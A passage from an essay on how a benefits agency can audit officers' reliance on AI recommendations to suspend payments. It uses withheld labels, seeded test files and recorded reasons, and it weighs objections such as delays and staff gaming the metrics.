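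| Deciding fact and what would have changed the decision | Stock reasons and missing inquiries | That the stated reason was the real one |
| Results on test files and after appeals | Errors caught, and good advice wrongly rejected | How he decided a particular claim |

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) used a version of the second record. Participants made a prediction, saw AI advice and then decided again, and the difference between the two answers measured their reliance on the advice. In an office, the most useful figure would be how often officers who first chose to keep paying switched to suspension after seeing the label.

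The files without a recommendation can show the label's effect across the whole office. For example, an office might handle 10,000 flagged files a year and withhold the label from officers in 500 of them. If officers suspend payment in 30 percent of those 500 and 55 percent of the rest, the label raises the suspension rate by about 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four. This means roughly 2,400 additional suspensions a year, in doubtful cases that neither the officer nor a court could identify one by one. The comparison does not show whether the suspensions were wrong, so the agency would also have to check a sample against payslips.

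*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) separates four outcomes that are useful to measure with test files: following correct advice, overriding wrong advice, following wrong advice and overriding correct advice. An officer who rejected everything would catch every seeded error but would also reject all the correct advice.

Test files are much better at revealing a badly designed workflow than a careless employee, so managers should be careful about ranking individuals on these results. If an officer catches five of ten seeded errors, his true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 81 percent. If a dozen officers together catch 60 of 120, the plausible range for the office is about 41 to 59 percent.

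A court needs the record of the individual file. If Carl suspended the cleaner's payment after eight seconds without opening a document, the record would be strong evidence that he did not judge her case. If he spent 20 minutes on it and wrote down what would have changed his mind, she would have difficulty arguing that nobody had decided, though she could still argue that he was wrong.

### Objections to the new workflow

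More careful review could delay decisions that help people. An asylum seeker waiting for protection or a family waiting for its first benefit payment gains nothing from a compulsory pause. The agency can address this by requiring the full review only for decisions that take something away, and letting straightforward grants through quickly. Suspending a payment would then take more work than continuing it. This also steers officials, but the agency can defend it openly if wrongly stopping a payment does more harm than wrongly continuing one. Some claimants would still be harmed, because a person who really was overpaid will owe more by the time the officer finishes.

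Staff may also learn to write formulaic reasons or have a chatbot write them, and a longer text box would only make these reasons longer. Reasons are harder to fake when staff must state the deciding fact and what would have changed the decision, because a second officer can compare both with the file. If Carl writes that the payslips show undeclared work and the file contains no payslips, the second officer can see that his reason is false. The second officer needs to read only a random sample, though someone has to pay for that time too. A plausible reason may still not be the real one, so the agency also needs the files without a recommendation.

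Finally, officers may change their behaviour to suit whatever the agency measures. They could leave payslips open without reading them, or reject a few recommendations at random to look independent. The agency can reduce the incentive by setting no targets for review time or overrides, and by counting sound recommendations that officers reject as well as errors they catch. It should also use the figures to correct the program, the screen and the workload before it uses them to discipline anyone. An officer who expects a reprimand for every seeded error he misses may start rejecting sound recommendations in case they are tests.
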